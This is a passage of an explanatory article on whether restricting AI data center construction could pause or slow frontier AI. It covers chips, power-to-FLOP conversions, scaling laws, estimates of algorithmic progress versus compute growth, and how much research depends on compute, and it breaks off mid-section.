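# Data center restrictions as a way to pause frontier AI

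## What is AI compute, and why might controlling it control AI?

Data center restrictions are laws and official decisions that stop or limit construction of the buildings where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A common form is the moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building these sites. Some lawmakers and campaigners support moratoriums as a way to slow or pause the development of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Frontier models need a great deal of compute, the calculating capacity used to train and run AI. Compute comes from specialized chips, which must be housed in buildings with large supplies of power and cooling. Supporters argue that without these buildings, the models would stop improving or improve more slowly.

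### Chips, FLOP and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia sells about half of all AI chips, while Google and Amazon design their own. One chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware.

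A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one of these calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP. The speed depends on how precise the numbers are. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data sheet from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. Because chips differ so much, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

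An AI data center is a building, or several neighboring ones, full of such chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. It differs from an ordinary data center mainly in density. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators pump liquid past the chips and expel the heat outdoors through large cooling units.

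Power is the usual measure of a data center's size. The largest known AI data center by this measure has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, or about one gigawatt (GW), by Epoch AI's count. Amazon owns the site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Most of the money therefore goes into equipment that an owner could install elsewhere.

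### What developers use compute for

In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Research experiments are trial runs that a company's staff use to test new methods before committing to a large run. Inference is running a finished model, either for customers or for the company's own engineers.

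Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes only a small fraction of what developers spend on compute for research and development, although public debate tends to center on it. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thought it likely that OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

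One data center can host all of this work, and its owner can change the mix without a permitting office's approval. Most AI compute also probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A restriction that removes chips may therefore take them from a frontier training run, from a chatbot's customers or from a company that trains no large models.

### From the chip factory to a trained model

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips and send the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Each of these firms could hold up the whole supply chain, and governments can force them to stop supplying particular customers.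 The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and several allies also control exports of memory and chipmaking machines. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total.

Finished chips need a building to house them, and companies typically have to file for building, water and air-quality permits. The air permit matters because data centers keep diesel generators for emergencies, and some burn natural gas on site as their main power supply. Under the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements, and gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit within hours. A city or county can stop a project by refusing permission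 to build, an air regulator can refuse to permit the generators, and a utility can decline to connect the site. Developers can sometimes get around a slow utility by generating their own power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Elon Musk's company xAI may have installed turbines before it had permits for them, according to Epoch AI.

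Once the chips are running, their owner controls who can use them. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies can cut off a customer, and a government could order them to do so. The last point of control is the training run, which the developer can cancel and a government can forbid through a direct limit, a rule on the training, capability or use of models rather than on data centers.

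Output from this supply chain can grow only as fast as its slowest step, which changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that from late 2024 to early 2025 the slowest step was advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins processors and memory. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. If memory is scarcer than floor space, canceling a data center barely reduces the world's compute, because its chips can go into another building. A moratorium begins to limit compute when suitable buildings run short before chips do.

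### The case for compute as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail why efforts to control AI might start with compute rather than with people or software. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and they did not all favor the same policies.

Their argument has two parts. Compute matters, because developers have obtained better models with striking regularity by using more of it. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, far faster than chips improved per dollar, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. And compute is unusually easy to govern, for reasons that come down to four properties:

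- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of chips, a large facility and a great deal of power.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A handful of companies control the key steps of production.

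Data, algorithms and talent each do badly on at least one of these counts. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Sastry and colleagues write that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

They also considered how a government might use compute to set the pace of AI. It could cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year, or buy most of the cutting-edge chips at market price and release them gradually from a "compute reserve". They wrote that even the reserve would slow progress without reversing it. Total compute would still grow, existing chips would keep working, and developers would keep finding better methods and data. At a minimum, a construction moratorium would also leave existing chips in use and developers free to improve their methods and data.

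Sastry and colleagues acknowledged a deeper weakness. Each year developers need less compute to reach any given level of capability, and each dollar buys more of it. Controlling compute therefore becomes less effective at restricting capabilities that already exist. It remains more effective at the frontier, provided that the best models continue to need the most compute and that companies cannot easily spread one training run over many small sites. This partly answers the objection for a policy aimed at frontier models, but both conditions could change.

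The argument is also harder to apply to buildings. Sastry and colleagues make it about compute as a whole, and both of their pace-setting proposals act on chips. Not all four properties hold as well for buildings.

AI data centers are easier to detect than chips, because a chip fits in a suitcase while a data center has rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation, all visible from space. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track sites that hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute (range 30% to 79%), but it omits many smaller and older sites. Finding a data center also does not reveal which models run inside it or for whom.

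Compute is easier to measure from chips than from data centers. A permit may state a building's megawatts, but the same megawatts yield very different amounts of compute depending on the hardware. Controlling buildings also gives less power to exclude particular developers. A cloud company can turn away one developer and serve another, but a county that refuses a permit only keeps a building off one piece of land, and the developer can build or rent elsewhere. Distance is a small obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may need ten seconds to write a long answer.

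AI data centers are concentrated in the United States, although no single company dominates their construction the way TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Few countries could quickly absorb the rest of the American buildout. Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which equals about 5% of US power generation, but 25% of Japan's and 90% of Britain's. A nationwide US restriction could therefore limit the supply of compute in a way that a county's could not, and the size of the effect would depend on how much of the displaced construction other countries could take.

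### From gigawatts to FLOP

Building restrictions deal in megawatts, while rules on models usually deal in FLOP. Converting one into the other takes three assumptions. Suppose that a site is full of H100s, each of which needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. Suppose that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is the 16-bit figure rounded up. And suppose 40% utilization, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their peak in practice because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Then for one gigawatt:

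- Number of chips: 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 700,000
- Working speed: 700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second
- Time to perform 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (2.8 × 10^20) ≈ 360,000 seconds, or about four days

The total of 10^26 is a useful mark because a US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above it.

The power figure is somewhat low. Sastry and colleagues cite 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or nearly 1.3 per chip, before networking, storage and cooling. Epoch AI's usual allowances for those raise the figure to between 1.7 and 2.0 kilowatts per chip. A gigawatt can then power 490,000 to 570,000 chips and needs five or six days, which is still the same order of magnitude.

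Newer chips change the result much more. For a 100 MW site with its latest system, Vera Rubin, Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second at 16 bits and 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Scaled up to a gigawatt, and again at 40% utilization, the comparison looks like this:

| Chips in 1 GW | Number format | Peak FLOP per second | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
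| 700,000 H100s | 16-bit | 7 × 10^20 | 4 days |
| 700,000 H100s | 8-bit | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2 days |
| 400,000 Rubins | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^21 | 43 hours |
| 400,000 Rubins | 8-bit | 7 × 10^21 | 10 hours |

The 8-bit rows are closer to current practice, since most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers as far as Epoch AI can tell. At 8-bit precision, a gigawatt of Rubins does about five times as much work as a gigawatt of H100s, which makes it equal to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis and the largest in the world by compute, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of computing equipment.

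A cap on megawatts only loosely limits compute. Leading chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so an owner barred from expanding a site can still increase its compute by replacing the chips. That gain is much smaller than the recent growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, which has been about 2.5-fold a year.

### Pause, slowdown and delay

People who want to "pause AI" by stopping data center construction may have different outcomes in mind. In a pause, the most capable models stop improving. In a slowdown, they keep improving, but more slowly. A one-time delay makes every later advance arrive late by the same amount, without changing the rate of improvement.

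Some round numbers show why the difference matters. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that rate would otherwise continue, the gains from today would be:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 14 | 28 | 42 |
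| Pause throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slowdown to half the rate | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| One-time delay of six months | 7 | 21 | 35 |

The slowdown and the delay look the same after one year. After that, the slowdown's gap keeps widening, while the delay's stays at seven points. An observer who sees progress fall short in the first year of a restriction therefore can't yet tell which one it has caused.

Delays, slowdowns and pauses also have different causes. If a large site opens six months late but everything after it stays on the old schedule, the result is at most a delay. A lasting reduction in the growth of compute could cause a slowdown. A pause would be much harder to cause, because developers would have to stop finding improvements on the chips they already have. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes, so a ban that spares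 projects already under construction could take a year or more to reduce the supply of compute.

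## How much of AI progress comes from using more compute?

A shortage of data centers can slow AI progress only to the extent that it depends on compute. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a little under half of recent progress at the frontier came from larger training runs. The rest came from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that achieve the same capability with less compute. The split is very uncertain and has probably shifted from year to year. If the estimates are roughly right, stopping all growth in compute would cut the pace of progress by a little under half, and slowing that growth would cut it by less.

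### Scaling laws

The belief that more compute produces better models rests largely on scaling laws, formulas that relate the size of a training run to the resulting model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity, a term that often appears in this debate, expresses the same thing on a different scale. The simplest scaling law is a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

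Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Similar laws hold for model size and the amount of training data, and each is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*).

The exponent α is small, about 0.05 for compute in the first published estimates. At that value, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, since 10^-0.05 ≈ 0.89, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Adding the same number of chips every year yields smaller and smaller improvements, so a developer that relies on compute needs its supply to keep multiplying.

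The first widely used version of the law came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted a law with separate terms for the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training text D:

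L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher.

With Chinchilla, DeepMind got a better model from the same compute by allocating it differently, which is algorithmic progress. The constants in a scaling law describe one set of methods, so when the methods improve, a developer can reach the same loss with less compute.

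The laws also predict a future model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, but not whether it will be able to write software or plan an experiment. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published loss figures for its models in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. And the laws describe only pretraining, although developers now get much of a model's skill from reinforcement learning afterwards.

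### How fast is compute growing?

How much of AI progress comes from using more compute depends on whose compute one counts. Sastry and colleagues reported that training compute for notable models doubled every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic's total spending on compute was quadrupling each year as of November 2026, and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A dollar also buys more compute each year, so the amount of compute has likely grown faster than the spending.

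Compute capacity across the industry has grown more slowly than leading developers' compute, by 2.6-fold in a year in Epoch AI's chip sales data, so leading developers seem to have been taking a growing share of it. A restriction on data center construction would affect any one developer only through its effect on the industry's total capacity.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because developers usually improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two effects. Its central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

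Most benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues therefore first put models on a common scale. Using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they fitted one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index. On the paper's scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

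They then related capability c to training compute F:

c = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with additional compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

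Twelve models from one company are a thin basis for this estimate, and the result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Share of the 0.55-unit trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5-fold | 0.30 | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 0.26 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 0.40 | 73% |
| Average k | 6-fold | 0.297 | 54% |

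With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. The last column, derived from their figures, varies much less than the second. It is also more useful for compute policy because it gives the share of the trend that would continue if training runs stopped growing. Even so, the paper's full range for the gain at fixed compute, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, is equivalent to about a fifth to nine-tenths of the trend.

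The same figures imply that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the older fourfold figure. If better methods account for 0.297 of the 0.55 units, larger runs account for about 0.25, which requires that growth rate at k = 0.168.

### Why the price of AI falls faster

Epoch AI has also published a larger number that is easy to mistake for the rate of algorithmic progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the decline at about 47% a quarter since 2023.

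The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell 750-fold in just under 18 months. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached that score for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later did so for about 0.04 cents. This drop is much steeper than the average trend, and other benchmarks have given very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance.

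The 13-fold figure refers to the cost of using a finished model, while Ho and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train one. Customers' costs can fall without training becoming more efficient, because chips get cheaper, a provider serves more customers from each chip, or competition cuts profit margins. A developer can also use extra compute to train a small model for longer so that it costs less to run, which lowers the price of an answer but raises the compute needed for training.

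The price trend also tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, which the best models may have passed long before. It shows how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap and widely available, but little about how quickly new abilities appear at the frontier, which a pause is meant to stop. The 13-fold figure therefore cannot replace the sixfold one in an estimate of what a freeze on compute would do.

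### Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and co-founded Anthropic, gave unusually direct evidence on this question on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on how AI companies might agree to slow down, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He and McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Outside estimates had typically been too high, as Faisal (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

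A training run of that size no longer needs an exceptional data center. A 100 MW site full of Nvidia's Rubin chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in about four days at 8-bit precision, based on the previous section's arithmetic.

Kaplan thought that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research. But he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that developers still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text generated by other models).

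The two statements are consistent because one concerns single training runs and the other a company's total use of compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, yet most of its released models took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Most of the additional compute must have gone to research or to serving customers instead. So the disclosure is weaker evidence against data center restrictions than it first appears. It shows that a developer with good enough methods can train a strong model with modest compute, but how much compute Anthropic used to find those methods is unknown.

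The word "most" also leaves room for important exceptions, because Anthropic did not list the models and its largest ones may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with higher figures for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's most capable released model at the time. Nesov thought the models below 10^26 FLOP probably included Opus 4.5 to 4.8. His own guess for Fable 5.0 was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he expected Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27. These are one forum user's estimates, and he had just lowered an earlier one for the Opus 4 models because of the disclosure.

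The statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic had stronger ones in internal use. A model's own total would also exclude the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Nesov suspected that Opus 4.8 might owe some of its ability to training on the outputs of a Mythos model. If so, a run below 10^26 FLOP depended on another that may have been well above that level.

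Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) had put more weight on compute than Kaplan does. It called compute scaling "the key to AI progress", counting compute for both training and inference, but it also treated algorithms and data as crucial. Kaplan claims that algorithms contributed more than larger training runs did, but he published no growth rate for either, so outsiders cannot check how much more.

### What would be left if compute stopped growing?

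A simple growth account turns these rates into an estimate. Economists use similar accounts to divide a country's growth between additional inputs, such as machinery, and better ways of using them. Suppose each year physical compute grows by a factor of g, and algorithmic progress multiplies what each unit of compute can achieve by a factor of a. Effective compute, the product of these two quantities, then grows by a factor of g × a per year.

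Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. The yearly gain in capability is then proportional to ln(g × a), which equals ln g + ln a. If compute stops growing but nobody switches off existing chips, g becomes 1 and ln g becomes zero. The remaining share of the original pace is:

ln a / (ln a + ln g)

With g = 4 and a = 6, the share of progress that would continue is 1.79 / (1.79 + 1.39), or about 56%. This would be a substantial slowdown, but still far from a pause. A frontier that had been rising 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would keep rising by about eight, gaining 24 points over three years instead of 42.

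Other values of g and a give different results:

| Algorithmic progress per year (a) | Compute was doubling (g = 2) | Compute was tripling (g = 3) | Compute was quadrupling (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 39% | 33% |
| 3-fold | 61% | 50% | 44% |
| 6-fold | 72% | 62% | 56% |
| 20-fold | 81% | 73% | 68% |
| 50-fold | 85% | 78% | 74% |

Algorithms contribute more than half of the progress when a is larger than g, which is one way to read Kaplan's word "dominated". If the compute in Anthropic's individual training runs had been growing slowly, the left-hand column would describe those runs better than the right-hand one.

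Real restrictions are likely to slow the growth of compute rather than stop it, and the account predicts much smaller effects in that case. With a = 6, progress would continue at 91% of its former pace if compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, and at 78% if it fell to twofold. If owners could add compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, compute would grow by about 40% a year and progress would continue at 67% of its former pace.

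A one-time loss of compute has even less effect. If developers lost a tenth of their compute and growth then resumed at the old rate, they would reach each later level of capability about 12 days late. Losing half would set them back by less than three months.

### Will algorithmic progress stay the same?

All these figures assume that algorithmic progress continues unchanged after compute stops growing. It could slow down, because researchers need compute to test new methods and because some methods work better at larger scale. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, one technique saves only 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer whose runs had stopped growing would miss any gains that appear only in larger runs. The growth account would count those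 gains as algorithmic, even though they depend on more compute.

Algorithmic progress could also speed up, since AI systems now do part of the research. If the algorithmic progress factor a rose from 6 to 24, it would fully offset a freeze on compute that had been quadrupling, because 24 is 4 × 6. Some recent evidence points toward faster progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, studied the losses of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

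Both findings have less dramatic explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, together with compute it had not yet used for pretraining. If so, the sudden fall in loss came partly from larger training runs and partly from a research backlog that OpenAI could use only once. As for Anthropic, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's capability scores had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

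A few data points from two companies cannot settle this. Until there is better evidence, treating *a* as constant is a reasonable starting point for the account but a weak basis for predicting the effects of a multi-year restriction.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

The account also treats training compute as a single quantity that raises capability in a predictable way. That was a better description of AI development when pretraining accounted for nearly all of it. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, and he used published losses to show how much it therefore misses. Anthropic scored models from both companies on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

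| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so losses can only be compared between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from OpenAI's full series of models that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

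Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At roughly the same time, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Gains from reinforcement learning can be attributed to algorithms or to compute, depending partly on how compute is counted. Reinforcement learning was a better method, but it also takes compute, and at first it took only a small part of the total. If a training run uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, and the developer raises the amount for reinforcement learning to ten, that amount grows tenfold but total compute grows by only 9%. Someone who measured only total compute would attribute almost all the resulting improvement to algorithms.

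Such a shift cannot continue for long. Once reinforcement learning uses half of a training run's compute, doubling it raises the total by 50%. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to methods may therefore have come from scaling up reinforcement learning while it still used little compute. If so, a freeze on compute would slow AI more than one would expect from the 56% figure. According to backslashN, McCandlish did specify that the figure of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, so these later stages had not yet made most training runs at Anthropic very large.

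The training total leaves out the compute used for inference. A reasoning model often scores higher when it can write more before answering, and developers usually report results at settings that allow it to write a lot. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores depend on inference compute, but their equation includes only training compute. Some of the improvement that their method attributes to algorithms may therefore come from longer answers that use more compute. A limit on total compute would also restrict this source of progress, since companies would have to divide the same chips among more customers and longer tasks.

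Better hardware design has the opposite effect. Running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Both can improve faster than calculating speed. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in FLOP per second grew 2.6-fold.

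## Can AI research keep its pace if compute stops growing?

The estimate that 56% of AI progress would continue under a freeze on compute assumes that methods keep improving sixfold a year. But that rate comes from a period when developers were rapidly expanding their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the total number of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Whether a freeze would slow algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers need to find new methods, and on whether more research labor, human or automated, can make up for a shortage of compute.

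### How much compute does a new method take?

Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a change to training will help. They write the code, train one small model with the change and one without it, and compare the losses. If the change helps, they try it on larger models, because it may still fail at larger scale. Other ideas take little computation to test but need many chips. For example, a new way of dividing a model among thousands of processors gives the same mathematical result as the old one, so a few training steps are enough to test it, but those steps must run on a large cluster.

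*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips. A single H100 at 40% utilization could repeat them in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, but one of those nine, ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

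A researcher could have developed about half of the innovations with only eight H100s, or with only as much total compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A construction freeze would restrict compute far less than either cap.

However, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP, which a gigawatt of H100s could still perform in about an hour. A freeze would therefore put few individual innovations out of reach, but it would limit how many a company could test. If the compute per innovation kept growing at that rate, a fixed stock of chips could support only about a sixteenth as many after three years. That probably overstates the problem,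 since researchers used more compute partly because they had more. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner.

The catalog's compute figures are also too low in one important respect, because they cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts and many of the later, larger tests that showed a method was worth adopting. They also exclude reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

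### Why some methods pay off only at large scale

Those later tests matter because a small experiment may not show how good a method is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They reversed improvements to a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

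Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the training runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap was about 77-fold at the training scale of 2017, and they extrapolated a 352-fold gap at the scale of 2023, even for an early form of transformer.

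DeepMind's Chinchilla correction, which rebalanced model size and training data, also became more valuable with scale and added another factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the methods from the period combined might have produced only a 20-fold gain.

A developer whose training runs stopped growing would miss such gains and might also overlook new methods whose advantage barely shows at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulatory or physical limits on compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

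A freeze would slow progress less than a literal reading of the 88% figure implies. If 88% of the sixfold yearly gain depended on ever larger runs, only about 7% of progress would continue, and a freeze would be nearly a pause. But if the largest runs had stayed at their 2017 size, developers would still have gained about 77-fold by switching to transformers. Anthropic also disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that recent methods have worked without record-breaking runs.

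The study also extrapolates a long way. The largest model in its experiments had 29 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 2,400 times as many. The experiments did not test better training data, and the study stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which the firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A delivery company with one driver for every van gains almost nothing by hiring more drivers without buying more vans, so its elasticity is close to zero. Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

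Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this idea to AI research, with a standard formula that combines research compute K and labor L into research effort F:

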